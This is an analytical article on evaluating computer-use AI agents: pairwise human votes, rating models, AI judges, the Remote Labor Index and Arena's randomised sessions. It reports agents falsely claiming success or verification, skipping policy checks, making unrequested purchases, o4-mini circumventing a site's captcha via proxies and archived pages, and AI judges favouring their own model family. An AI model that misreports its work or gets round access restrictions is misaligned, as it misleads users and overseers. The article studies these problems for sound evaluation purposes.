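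A platform can correct the task mix in the same way. If 80 of 100 votes concern coding and 20 concern browsing, but the leaderboard is meant to represent both equally, each browsing vote needs four times the weight of a coding vote. The weighted votes are then about as informative as 64 unweighted ones.

The platform also has to publish the mix of tasks and keep it stable. If its users move from mostly coding to mostly browsing, A's lead over B will shrink and eventually reverse, even though neither agent has changed. Publishing the win rates by category would let readers apply their own weights. Someone who only needs an agent for browsing could then see that A wins 30% of those comparisons, and choose B.

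## What people reward when they compare trajectories

An agent's fitted strength measures whatever makes voters choose its trajectories over others, which could be a correct result, a sensible route, a well-timed question or a confident closing message. The Bradley–Terry model is fitted only to the votes, so it cannot separate these causes. To find out what voters reward, researchers have to record something besides the vote. Computer Agent Arena and BrowserArena both did this, and both also asked new people to rejudge some of the trajectories.

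### The Computer Agent Arena leaderboard

Wang and colleagues collected 3,418 votes, 1,773 from the public and 1,645 from paid workers on Prolific, a site that recruits people for studies. They removed near-duplicate tasks, off-topic requests, sessions with technical faults and votes on agents dropped for poor performance. This left 2,201 votes from 1,058 people on 12 agents. They also removed tasks that needed an online account, a payment or a system change such as a reboot. The votes therefore contain little evidence about how agents handle these tasks, where a careless agent could do the most harm.

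The ratings are centred on 1000, and the last column gives the share of each agent's attempts that voters marked correct:

| Agent | Rating | Votes | Marked correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1167 | 416 | 52.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1140 | 507 | 52.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 1092 | 533 | 49.9% |
| Operator | 1064 | 511 | 37.4% |
| CoAct-1 | 1043 | 110 | 41.8% |
| OpenCUA | 1023 | 109 | 38.5% |
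| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1023 | 425 | 35.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1002 | 108 | 34.3% |
| o4-mini | 895 | 266 | 15.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 895 | 504 | 15.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 837 | 432 | 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 829 | 377 | 11.8% |

The newest of these agents date from August 2025, so the ranking is a poor guide to the agents available in late 2026. CoAct-1, OpenCUA and GPT-5 have only about 110 votes each, and chance could easily explain the 41-point gap between the highest and lowest rated of the three.

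### Correct results and partial progress

Agents that voters mark correct more often also win more often. Across the 12 agents, the correlation between rating and share of attempts marked correct is 0.98. Part of this correlation may arise because the platform collects the preference and the correctness label from the same person on the same form, and someone who likes an attempt may be quicker to call it correct.

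Correctness also cannot explain the size of the rating gaps. If voters cared only about whether each attempt was correct, and declared a tie whenever both attempts had the same label, the difference between two agents' win rates would equal the difference between their correctness rates. Claude Sonnet 4 would then win 40.2 percentage points more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro. With ties counted as half-wins, it would score 70.1%, which corresponds to a rating lead of 148 points. Its actual lead is 338 points, which corresponds to an expected score of about 87%.

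| Pair | Lead from correctness alone | Actual lead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 over Gemini 2.5 Pro | 148 | 338 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet over GPT-4.1 | 97 | 186 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 over Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57 | 144 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 over Operator | 44 | 28 |

In the first three rows, voters must often have preferred the stronger agent even when both attempts failed or both succeeded. The last row shows the opposite pattern, but the rate for UI-TARS-1.5 is doubtful. An earlier chart in the same paper gives it as 39.2% of 434 attempts. If the leaderboard had only added 99 attempts to those 434, about 96 of the 99 would have to be correct to reach 49.9%. Some other agents have fewer votes in the leaderboard than in the chart, so the filtering also changed.

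If voters give credit for partial progress, that would explain why the leads are larger than correctness predicts. Wang and colleagues read 100 cases and found that users often preferred an agent that understood the request, got part of the way or recovered from a mistake, even if it did not finish. In one case, a user wanted every "challenges" in a document changed to "difficulties" and the changes highlighted in red. The user marked both attempts partially correct and preferred OpenAI's Computer-Use Preview to o3. These cases show that some voters give such credit, but not how often they do so overall, because the researchers chose which cases to read.

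### Speed, questions and repeated actions

Voters showed no consistent preference for faster or shorter runs. When both attempts were correct, the winner took 1.15 fewer steps and 1.9 seconds less on average, while differences between individual runs reached tens of steps. But voters judge only after both agents have finished, so they always wait for the slower one. Someone using a single agent at work would feel its delays more directly.

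Agents on the platform can pause to ask the user a question. Win rates were highest in runs with one or two questions and lower in runs with none or many. Wang and colleagues conclude that users value a timely clarification and dislike an agent that relies on them too much. But the pattern could also arise without any effect of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4, which Wang and colleagues name as one of the agents that ask good questions, also has the highest rating, so its runs may win for other reasons. An agent that asks four times may be stuck. A better test would run the same agent on the same tasks with the question function switched on and off.

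The findings on repetition and reflection have the same problem. Agents that repeated nearly identical actions won less often, and agents whose written reasoning contained words such as "retry" or "mistake" won more often. Both measures also correlated with correctness, so voters may have responded to the results instead of the behaviour.

### Reversals against OSWorld

OSWorld is a benchmark of desktop tasks on which programs check the results. Wang and colleagues report striking reversals between its ranking and theirs, but their chart of the reversals does not match their own leaderboard. These are the ranks of the five agents that appear in both:

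| Agent | Arena leaderboard | Arena, in the comparison chart | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Operator | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The arena leaderboard has the same order as OSWorld, except that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and UI-TARS-1.5 swap places. Claude 3.7 Sonnet leads UI-TARS-1.5 by 48 points in the arena, which is probably more than chance. The arena order differs more from the rankings on two web benchmarks, WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks behind both UI-TARS-1.5 and Operator on these benchmarks, but ahead of both in the arena.

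CoAct-1, the other main example, can write code and call software tools as well as click. Its developers reported a 60.1% success rate on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark. In the arena, voters marked 41.8% of its attempts correct. Wang and colleagues say it was competitive on technical work such as debugging, but often used code when clicking would have worked better. This is plausible, but the two percentages come from different tasks, and a lower figure on harder or vaguer tasks would not by itself show a weakness. CoAct-1's rating is also uncertain by roughly 50 points either way, so it could rank anywhere from about third to eighth.

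Wang and colleagues attribute the reversals partly to the mix of tasks. They had an AI model judge which of 1,000 arena tasks were similar to OSWorld's, and it picked 207. UI-TARS-1.5 did better on those, which would be consistent with its developers having tuned it to such tasks. But 207 votes give each agent only about 60 comparisons, so the gap between two agents' ratings has a standard error of about 50 points. The ratings in their chart span only about 120 points, so the change in order could be due to chance.

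The agents in the chart span 311 points on the main leaderboard, which suggests that the chart's ratings come from a different calculation. In the split by type of task, the gaps between agents were largest for finding information and creating content, and smaller for operating menus and managing the system. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that open-ended tasks separate agents more. However, the first two types make up 73% of all tasks. If the calculation started every agent at 1000 and adjusted its rating as votes came in, the types with the most votes would show the largest gaps anyway.

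They also created a score that rewards agents for being correct evenly across task types, and found that it correlates at 0.95 with the arena rating. They conclude that the arena rewards generalists. But the score is built from correctness rates, which already track the ratings closely, so the correlation is weak evidence that evenness matters apart from overall correctness.

### BrowserArena's top agent could not see the screen

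Anupam and colleagues published BrowserArena in October 2025, with 109 votes on five models: DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. R1 had the highest rating, although it was the only model that could not process screenshots. It worked from a list of the elements on each page.

This result has a large margin of error. With about 11 votes per pair, the standard error of a gap between two agents is around 65 points, so R1's first place may be luck. Many of the tasks also may not have needed vision. One of the sample tasks the researchers showed participants was to list the day's top CNN headlines, which an agent can read in the page's text.

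In a separate test of how agents handle pop-up banners, Anupam and colleagues gave each agent 80 tasks on the BBC's website, which reliably shows a privacy banner over part of the page. They had o4-mini read the agents' logs. R1 never detected the banner, yet it marked tasks as complete more often than any other agent. The researchers conclude that R1 could not recognize that its task was unfinished while the banner was open.

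The test does not fully support this conclusion. A banner hides the page from someone looking at the screen, but R1 may still receive the text beneath it in its list of elements, so it could have answered some questions correctly without closing any banner. Someone would have to check the answers to find out. The test does show that an agent's report that it completed a task is a poor measure of what it noticed along the way.

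### How often voters agree

Krippendorff's α compares the disagreement among judges with the disagreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

An α of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Wang and colleagues had three people label the same 100 samples and found an α of 0.72 for preferences, 0.78 for correctness, 0.70 for efficiency and 0.68 for safety. If A, B and tie are equally common verdicts, two voters would agree by chance one-third of the time, and an α of 0.72 means they agree about 81% of the time.

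Agreement in BrowserArena was lower. Anupam and colleagues collected 165 new verdicts on 25 earlier comparisons. Pairs of new voters agreed 57.6% of the time, which would be an α of about 0.36 under the same assumption. The majority of new voters matched the original verdict on 63.2% of tasks. After the researchers removed ties and forced a choice between the two agents, the majority matched the original verdict on every task, and agreement between new voters rose to 83%.

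Voters appear to mostly agree about which agent did better but differ in how large a difference they need before naming a winner. The Rao–Kupper model represents this needed difference as a threshold, but assumes it is the same for every voter. If voters do differ mainly in their thresholds, the order of the agents is more reliable than the raw agreement between voters suggests, while the number of ties depends heavily on who votes.

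The sample is too small to be sure. No whole number of tasks out of 25 gives 63.2%, but 12 out of 19 does, so the calculation probably left some tasks out. Removing ties would leave even fewer. If a dozen tasks remained, a true match rate of 78% would still produce a perfect result about one time in twenty.

Clear instructions and easier pairs both raise agreement. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), two people used written criteria to choose the better trajectory in each pair. Their Cohen's κ, which measures agreement between two judges, was 0.71 to 0.86. But the researchers had first discarded pairs on which their AI judges gave inconsistent answers, which probably removed many of the close ones. In *Deep Research Comparator*, voters comparing GPT Researcher with the platform's simple baseline split evenly on three of four fixed questions and 60 to 40 on the fourth.

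Judging whether a run succeeded is slightly easier than choosing a favourite. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) had graduate students watch phone agents' runs and mark each a success or failure. The students agreed 88.4% of the time, or about 0.77 after correcting for chance, which is almost the same as the 0.78 for correctness in Computer Agent Arena.

Random disagreement between voters makes the order less stable. When Wang and colleagues randomly altered 10% of their votes, the new ranking had a Kendall's τ of 0.87 with the original. With 30% altered, τ fell to 0.61. For 12 agents, a τ of 0.87 means that about 4 of the 66 pairs change order, and a τ of 0.61 means that about 13 do.

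### Process and outcome in a single vote

A vote combines an opinion about the result with an opinion about how the agent got there. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) score the two separately in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*. Their process score gives points for each part of the task that the agent carried out well, while their outcome score is a yes or no on whether the agent met the user's goal. If an agent finds the right product but a login page stops it from adding the product to the basket, it gets full marks for process and fails on outcome. Two careful voters could disagree about such a run without either making a mistake.

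Votes on final reports and votes on individual steps can favour different agents. On *Deep Research Comparator*, users voted on finished reports and could also approve or reject each step. GPT Researcher's reports had the highest rating, but users approved only 74.7% of its steps, compared with about 90% for each of its two rivals. *Deep Research Comparator* suggests that this is because GPT Researcher displays short, loosely ordered progress messages. The step votes may therefore measure how well an agent presents its process more than how well it researches.

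Automatic checks and an AI judge also ranked two coding agents differently. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) combines automatic checks with an AI judge's scores for the result, instruction following, avoidable mistakes, tool use and pleasantness. In July 2026, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 passed the automatic checks on 90.6% of runs, while the company's own agent with Opus 4.7 passed on 81.2%. But the judge scored the company's agent higher on all five qualities, including 94 to 80 for the result.

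Voters may also disagree about whether a clever workaround is good. Expedia blocked BrowserArena's agents with a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors. In 220 tasks on that site, o4-mini was the only agent to try public proxies and archived copies of pages. One voter might reward this as persistence, while another might object to it as getting around a restriction.

### What a replay hides

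Wang and colleagues found that voters often could not see CoAct-1's tool errors, because screen replays omit background commands. Voters saw little happen and could not tell whether the agent had misunderstood the task or its tool had crashed. They may also overrate an agent that runs a harmful command in the background, because the replay does not show that either.

Rosset and colleagues describe failures that appear on the screen only briefly, in a single screenshot in the middle of a long run. They look separately for side effects that nobody asked for, such as buying a warranty along with a product. A voter who checks only that the right product is in the basket can miss the warranty.

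Agents can also reach correct results through bad procedure. Cao and colleagues studied customer-service agents and found violations, such as skipped policy checks, in 27% to 78% of the runs that a benchmark counted as successes. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) cites that study and examines the opposite problem, in which the agent fails but claims success. For example, an airline agent might announce a $686 refund when the database contains no record of one.

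Advani found false claims of this kind in 616 (36%) of 1,730 failed runs by models such as Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The share was 45% for airline tasks and 47% for retail, but 3% for telecom, where a simulated customer could check the device. False claims may be rarer when someone else can see the result, although the telecom tasks also differed in other ways.

An agent can raise its rating by falsely claiming success. Suppose A and B succeed on the same 60% of tasks and fail on the same 40%, but A always claims success and B admits failure. If voters believe A in half of the failed comparisons and call every other comparison a tie, A scores 60%, counting ties as half a win, and leads by 70 points, even though B is equally capable and more honest. Voters who can open the finished file or look at the account are more likely to catch A's false claims.

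The problem persists in newer models. In October 2026, Diao and colleagues examined playable videos that failed an automatic check of the technical requirements. For these videos, 10 of GPT-6 Astra's 14 final reports still contained a claim that the work had been verified, as did 3 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 11.

Long trajectories make all of this harder to notice. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) describes runs of hundreds of steps in which each step depends on earlier ones, and cites the high cost of human evaluation as a reason to try AI judges. Podivilov and colleagues call grading long coding runs by hand "exhausting and error-prone". BrowserArena's new voters averaged 57 seconds per verdict, which would leave about half a second per step for someone comparing two 50-step trajectories.

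Paying per comparison can also encourage people to hurry. Computer Agent Arena paid 50 cents per comparison. At its stated rate of £6 an hour, or roughly $8, that covers less than four minutes, but the two agents need about 15 minutes to run.

### The task's author or an independent voter

The person who wrote a task knows what they meant by the instruction. If they asked for a table through one booking site and the agent used another, only they can say whether the site mattered. This is a strong reason to let task writers vote when instructions are short and vague.

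Independent voters have other advantages. Several of them can judge the same pair, so the platform can measure their agreement, and the others can outvote a careless voter. They can follow common criteria, and they have not spent fifteen minutes hoping that their own task would work. An expert can also spot an error that the author cannot, such as a wrong formula in a spreadsheet. CoArena drops the author's vote once anyone else has voted, which secures these advantages but loses the only direct evidence of what the author wanted.

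BrowserArena cannot settle which group's verdicts are better, because the two groups did different work. The original voters wrote the task, watched both runs and labelled the individual steps, in sessions with a median length of about 35 minutes. The new voters only gave verdicts, spending about a minute on each. Disagreements between the groups could have come from differences in knowledge of the task, time spent or the threshold for calling a tie.

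A platform could separate these explanations by asking authors to write down what matters before the agents start, then giving that note to independent voters. If the voters still disagreed with the author, missing knowledge would be a less likely explanation. Until someone runs such a test, it is best to treat authors' ratings as satisfaction with the agent's work, and outsiders' ratings as a judgment of how well the agent appears to have followed the written instruction.

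### AI models as judges

AI judges cost less than people and can read every step. Anupam and colleagues gave two AI judges the same material as their human voters. GPT-4o matched the original verdict on 68% of tasks and o4-mini on 58%, while the majority vote of a new group of people matched it on 63.2%. These figures are consistent with 13, 11 and 12 tasks out of 19, so the three are practically indistinguishable, although the researchers describe a sizable gap between AI judges and people.

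GPT-4o did better with only the written log (79%) than with both the log and the animation, and worse with only the animation (48%). The log-only result would be 15 of 19 tasks, two more than with both. This suggests that GPT-4o had trouble with the images, but both models were already old when the results came out in October 2025.

Newer judges do well at deciding whether a run succeeded. In April 2026, Rosset and colleagues presented a system that writes criteria for each task, finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and gives more weight to the screenshots than to the agent's claims. It agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, and it wrongly passed 1% to 8% of failed runs, while two older judges wrongly passed at least 22% and 45%. This is good evidence that careful design helps, but the standard here is human labels, so an error that both people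 and the system miss still counts as agreement.

*iOSWorld* (2026) shows how much the choice of judge matters. On 128 runs by a phone agent using Claude Opus 4.6, one AI judge was too lenient on 79 criteria and too strict on 69, so it had no strong bias. A second judge was too lenient on 188 criteria and gave an average score of 0.83, compared with 0.70 from people.

Judges that read only text can be easily misled. Advani asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to tell false claims of success from real ones. He scored them by AUROC, the chance that a judge finds a random false claim more suspicious than a random real success, so guessing scores 0.5. No judge exceeded 0.65 on the customer-service runs, even with the full task specification. A simple classifier that counted words reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. Confident closing language made the judges more likely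 to believe that an agent had finished, whether or not it had. Human voters may well have the same weakness, but this study did not compare them with the models.

In October 2026, Diao and colleagues ran the closest recent test of AI judges against preference votes. People and three panels of AI judges compared finished videos instead of trajectories. The panels' average scores gave nearly the same ranking of the nine agents as people's votes, with a rank correlation of 0.98, but matched people's choice of winner in only 73% of individual pairs. Agreement was 63% when the panels' scores for the two videos were close and 86% when they were far apart.

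Both results can be true because errors on single pairs average out over 239 tasks, provided they don't favour a particular agent. Some errors did favour particular agents, as people preferred GPT-5.6 Sol's videos 16 percentage points less often than the judges did, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's 11 points more often. If the judges rate two agents equally, a shift of 16 percentage points corresponds to a gap of about 115 rating points. More votes from the same judges would not remove this difference.

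AI judges can also favour agents from their own model family. Podivilov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each judge the same runs by agents built on those two models. The judges chose different winners in 23% of 157 comparisons. Each chose the agent from its own family in 18% of comparisons and the other agent in 5%. Pleasantness, the most subjective of the five qualities, had the most self-favouring disagreements. Both judges still preferred the GPT-5.5 agent on average, so the bias mattered mainly in close cases.

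How a judge uses ties affects the ratings too. In *LH-Bench* (2026), human experts nearly always named a winner, while an AI judge with a three-point scale often declared a tie. Both ranked Claude Code first, but its win rate was 81.5% with the experts and 69.0% with the AI judge. A leaderboard that switched from the experts to this judge would show a smaller lead for Claude Code on the same work.

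A platform that wants to use AI judges can check them by having people vote on a random sample of the same comparisons. It should compare the human and AI verdicts separately for each agent, since an overall agreement rate can hide a bias like the one that helped GPT-5.6 Sol. The judge could also show voters the steps where a tool failed, an unrequested purchase appeared or the closing message did not match the screen.

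## Ratings and absolute task success

Even if every voter noticed every error, a rating would not show how often an agent completes its tasks. Suppose voters always prefer a completed attempt to a failed one, and pick one at random when both succeed or both fail. Agent A completes a share *a* of its tasks and agent B a share *b*.

Let x be the share of comparisons in which only A succeeds, and y the share in which only B does. A wins all of the first group, none of the second and half of the rest:

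P(A beats B) = x + (1 − x − y)/2 = 1/2 + (x − y)/2

A's success rate is x plus the share of comparisons in which both succeed, and B's is y plus that same share. Subtracting one rate from the other gives x − y = a − b, so

P(A beats B) = 1/2 + (a − b)/2

This holds even if the agents tend to fail on the same tasks. Only the difference between the success rates affects the votes, so very different pairs of agents get the same rating gap:

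| A's success rate | B's success rate | A's win probability | A's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 54% | 28 |
| 54% | 46% | 54% | 28 |
| 90% | 82% | 54% | 28 |

Someone who gives A ten tasks can expect it to finish one if the first row applies and nine if the last row does. More votes would make the estimate of the 28-point difference more precise, but they would not show which row applies.

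A very large rating gap would limit the possible success rates. A 400-point lead means a 91% win probability, which under this rule requires success rates 82 percentage points apart, so A would have to complete at least 82% of its tasks. But this inference fails if voters also reward partial progress, as they do on Computer Agent Arena.

### A straight line instead of an S-curve

These votes do not follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Under the coin-toss rule, the win probability rises linearly with the difference in success rates, whereas in the model the log odds of a win are proportional to the difference in ratings.

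If three agents complete 90%, 50% and 10% of their tasks, then under the coin-toss rule the first beats the second 70% of the time, and the second beats the third 70% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model that matched those two rates would multiply the odds of 7 to 3 and predict that the first beats the third 84.5% of the time, but the coin-toss rule gives 90%. If every pair meets equally often, fitting the model to all three rates gives 72.5% for each pair of neighbours and 87.5% for the first agent against the third.

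The error nearly disappears when the success rates are close together. For agents that complete 20%, 10% and 0% of their tasks, the model predicts that the best agent will be preferred to the worst in 59.9% of comparisons, and the true figure is 60%.

As shown earlier, the model is exact if the agents' runs succeed independently and the platform drops every comparison without a preference. Each agent's worth is then its odds of success, which changes the rating gaps considerably. Success rates of 10% and 2% now put A 294 points ahead, and rates of 90% and 82% put it 118 points ahead. But rates of 18% and 10% also give 118 points, so the gap still does not determine how often the agents succeed.

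### Freelance projects with a human baseline

The Remote Labor Index measures both preference and absolute success on the same work. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, built it from 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. Each project has a client's brief, the input files and the result a paid professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The researchers keep 230 projects private so that developers cannot train on them.

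To measure absolute success, *Remote Labor Index* has three people compare an agent's work with a professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's by this standard.

The ratings come from separate comparisons between two agents' results, with the professional's result available for reference. Evaluators choose which result is closer to satisfying the brief and which has higher overall quality. The first answer counts as the vote if at least one agent failed the project, and the second counts if both succeeded. If one of the three evaluators chooses the first agent, another chooses the second and the other chooses a tie, the comparison counts as a tie.

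In October 2025 all the agents were close to zero. The ratings fix the human professionals at 1000, and the last column converts each agent's distance from 1000 into a chance of matching the professional:

| Agent | Rating | Automation rate | Rate implied by the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 509 | 2.5% | 5.6% |
| Grok 4 | 468 | 2.1% | 4.5% |
| ChatGPT agent | 454 | 1.3% | 4.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 441 | 2.1% | 3.8% |
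| GPT-5, command line | 436 | 1.7% | 3.7% |
| GPT-5, computer use | 431 | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 411 | 0.8% | 3.3% |

Manus's 98-point rating lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro means that evaluators should prefer its work about 64% of the time. Under the coin-toss rule, that preference rate would require success rates 27 percentage points apart. The actual difference was 1.7 percentage points, which would produce a rating lead of only 6 points. Nearly all of the rating gap therefore comes from comparisons between two failed projects in which one agent got closer to success than the other.

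The ratings and automation rates together show that Manus usually got closer than Gemini to what the client wanted, but that both agents' work was almost never good enough to use. Without the automation rates, a client might conclude that Manus was worth hiring. Six of Manus's projects were accepted and two of Gemini's, a difference that chance could easily produce, so a client who saw only those rates might think the two agents were equally useless. Manus would be the better choice for a first draft that a professional then finishes, but a poor choice for a client who wants a finished project.

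Even the automation rate depends on whether one counts projects or their dollar value. The projects Manus completed were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, which is lower than its share by number because they were cheaper than average. Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 completed five projects each, but Sonnet's were worth $1,280 and Grok's $858.

### What the human anchor adds

Anchoring the scale at 1000 to the professional's work can give the ratings an absolute meaning, because that work defines success. On most leaderboards, the anchor only sets a reference point. *Remote Labor Index* treats the automation rate as the probability that an agent wins or ties against the professional, so in principle an agent's rating relative to 1000 determines its success rate.

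The ratings in the table imply success rates about two to four times too high. Manus's 2.5% success rate should put it 636 points below the professionals, but it is only 491 below. An ordinary joint fit could not produce these ratings, because it would match the professionals' total number of wins, and these ratings predict too few wins for them against every agent. The calculation probably included a penalty that shrinks large rating gaps.

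The treatment of ties would cause another mismatch for very good agents. If an agent's work were always exactly as good as the professional's, its automation rate would be 100%. With ties counted as half-wins, its rating would be 1000, and would rise further only if its work were better than the professional's.

The two kinds of verdict also differ in reliability. Evaluators agreed on acceptance 94.4% of the time, but two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of projects would agree 94.2% of the time, because both would reject almost everything. The 94.4% figure therefore shows that evaluators agreed that most work was unacceptable, but it is little evidence of whether they agreed on the few successes. Taking a majority vote helps make the verdicts more reliable, and the researchers also audited every result marked as a success.

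When comparing agents with each other, evaluators gave the same verdict 56.9% of the time and chose opposite winners only 5.9% of the time. Most disagreements were between a tie and a winner, as in BrowserArena. These evaluators spent longer on each comparison than BrowserArena's did, averaging 17.4 minutes.

### From 2.5% to 15.8%

In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported automation rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The previous best was 4.17%. Import AI (2026) and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* give Fable 5's rate as 16.1%, a difference of less than one project in 240. The statistical uncertainty is much larger, since 38 successes in 240 projects give a 95% interval of roughly 12% to 21%.

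A leaderboard centred on its average agent might not show progress like this at all. If every agent improved by the same number of percentage points, all the ratings would stay the same under the coin-toss rule. If the ratings are anchored to the professionals instead, a rise from 2.5% to 15.8% should move the best agent from 636 points below them to 291 points below.

The improvement reflects the software and budget as well as the models. The Center for AI Safety ran the new models in Claude Code and Codex, with up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a graphics processor where needed. A second agent criticised each result, and the first revised it until the second accepted it or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. The 15.8% therefore describes Fable 5 with this software and budget, and it predates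 newer models such as Fable 5.2.

The same evaluation shows that a judge can get the order of the agents right and their success rates badly wrong. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened the files and decided whether a client would accept the work, and set its threshold so that it matched the human acceptance rate on four earlier agents. On the newer models, it was far too generous:

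| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge's ranking still had a correlation of 0.90 with the human one. Its scores may have been generous partly because it could not operate professional software well enough to inspect the work. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was untextured and malformed, which anyone who looked only at the picture would have missed.

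An automation rate is also specific to its collection of tasks. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on the index to go along with practical usefulness. But they warn that its projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score would not mean that agents could replace whole jobs. The projects exclude work that requires talking to the client or working in a team. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates did not fall on projects that took professionals longer, so a reader can't predict success from a project's length.

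### Arena's randomised sessions

Arena, the platform that made pairwise votes popular for chatbots, decided not to use them for its main agent leaderboard. In June 2026 it began ranking agents from single sessions in which people bring their own work, such as debugging a program or writing a report. Arena randomly assigns one model to each session and records what happens, so the user never compares two agents.

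With random assignment, no model systematically receives harder tasks than the others. Any difference between their average results is therefore due to the models themselves or to chance.

The estimate for a model is the average outcome of the sessions that used it, minus the average outcome across all models. If Tᵢ is the model chosen for session i and Yᵢ is the outcome, the estimated effect of model t is

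τ̂ₜ = (Σ wᵢYᵢ over sessions with Tᵢ = t) / (Σ wᵢ over sessions with Tᵢ = t) − (Σ wᵢYᵢ over all sessions) / (Σ wᵢ over all sessions)

The weight wᵢ = q(Tᵢ)/pᵢ(Tᵢ) corrects for the platform choosing some models more often than others. The denominator pᵢ(Tᵢ) is the probability that the platform chose model Tᵢ for session i, and q(Tᵢ) is the model's share in a fixed baseline mix, usually an equal share for every model.

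Suppose model X succeeded in 60% of 800 sessions and model Y succeeded in 40% of 200. The plain average is 56%, which is closer to X's rate because X had more sessions. With an equal baseline, each of X's sessions is weighted by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each of Y's by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted average is 50%, so X's effect is +10 percentage points and Y's is −10.

The result, which Arena calls net improvement, is still relative. Success rates of 25% and 5% would also give +10 and −10. Like a rating centred on the average, net improvement shifts when models join or leave. But individual sessions record absolute outcomes, so the platform could publish the success rates.

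At launch, Arena varied only the main model, but the method also allows other parts of an agent to vary, such as its tools or instructions. The platform would choose each part independently and weight each session by the product of the ratios for its parts. Each part's effect would be an average over the other parts, so a tool that helped one model and hurt another equally could appear to make no difference.

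### Five signals and their revisions

A session has no single outcome comparable to a vote. Arena initially calculated the effects separately for five signals and averaged them:

- *Confirmed success*: whether the user's last click on a task was approval or disapproval.
- *Praise against complaint*: whether the user's messages contained more explicit praise than complaints.
- *Steerability*: whether the user accepted the agent's fix after correcting it.
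- *Bash recovery*: how many further commands the agent needed to get one to work after its own mistake on the command line, with a penalty for giving up.
- *Tool hallucination*: whether the agent tried to call a tool that does not exist.

On the first leaderboard, Arena ranked GPT-5.5 (high reasoning) first, with a net improvement of 10.7%, and Grok 4.3 last, with −25.1%.

The original steerability and bash recovery signals covered only sessions in which something had gone wrong, and the model itself affected which sessions those were. Random assignment could not fix this flaw. Suppose one model makes 100 mistakes and fixes 80 after a correction, while a better one makes 20 and fixes 10. The first scores higher, 80% to 50%, but leaves twice as many mistakes unfixed.

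Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records how the platform corrected this. From 30 September, steerability covered every turn that could be judged, so a model gained credit for getting things right the first time. On 12 October, bash reliability replaced bash recovery. It measures failures per command, and an AI judge decides what qualifies as a failure because the old rules had flagged some correct tests and missed some hidden errors. Many models' positions changed. On 18 November, Arena announced another update with revised signals and definitions and a new Agent Arena Index.

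The choice of signals can decide the order even among the best models. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology site, gives these effects in percent for the week of 16 to 22 November:

| Model | Net improvement | Confirmed success | Praise against complaint | Steerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 27.4 ± 3.0 | 22.9 | 68.7 | 24.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) | 19.1 ± 2.1 | 18.9 | 41.4 | 17.9 |
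| Gemini 4 Neon (High) | 18.3 ± 2.5 | 19.0 | 44.2 | 21.0 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 16.1 ± 0.7 | 17.3 | 39.6 | 17.8 |

Gemini 4 Neon is ahead of Opus 5.5 on all three user signals in the table but behind it overall, so Opus's lead must come from the remaining signals. The difference is within the margin of error, but a user who cares mainly about the finished work might reasonably choose Neon.

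Equal weights also do not give the signals equal influence, because praise varies much more between models than confirmed success does. With five equally weighted signals, praise alone would account for about 5.5 points of Fable 5.2's 8.3-point lead over Opus 5.5, and confirmed success for less than one point.

### Pairs or single sessions

Giving two agents the same task removes differences in task difficulty from the comparison. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard. A completes 95% of the easy ones and 15% of the hard ones, and B completes 85% and 5%, so their overall success rates are 55% and 45%. With 200 runs, three designs would measure this 10-point difference with the following precision:

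| Design | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 100 pairs, ties allowed | 4.2 |
| 100 separate sessions for each agent | 7.0 |
| 100 pairs, voters must pick a winner | 9.9 |

Separate sessions would need about 2.8 times as many runs to match the precision of paired comparisons that allow ties. But pairing loses this advantage if voters cannot declare a tie. Both agents succeed or both fail in 81.5% of these comparisons, and picking a winner at random in each of those adds more noise than pairing removes.

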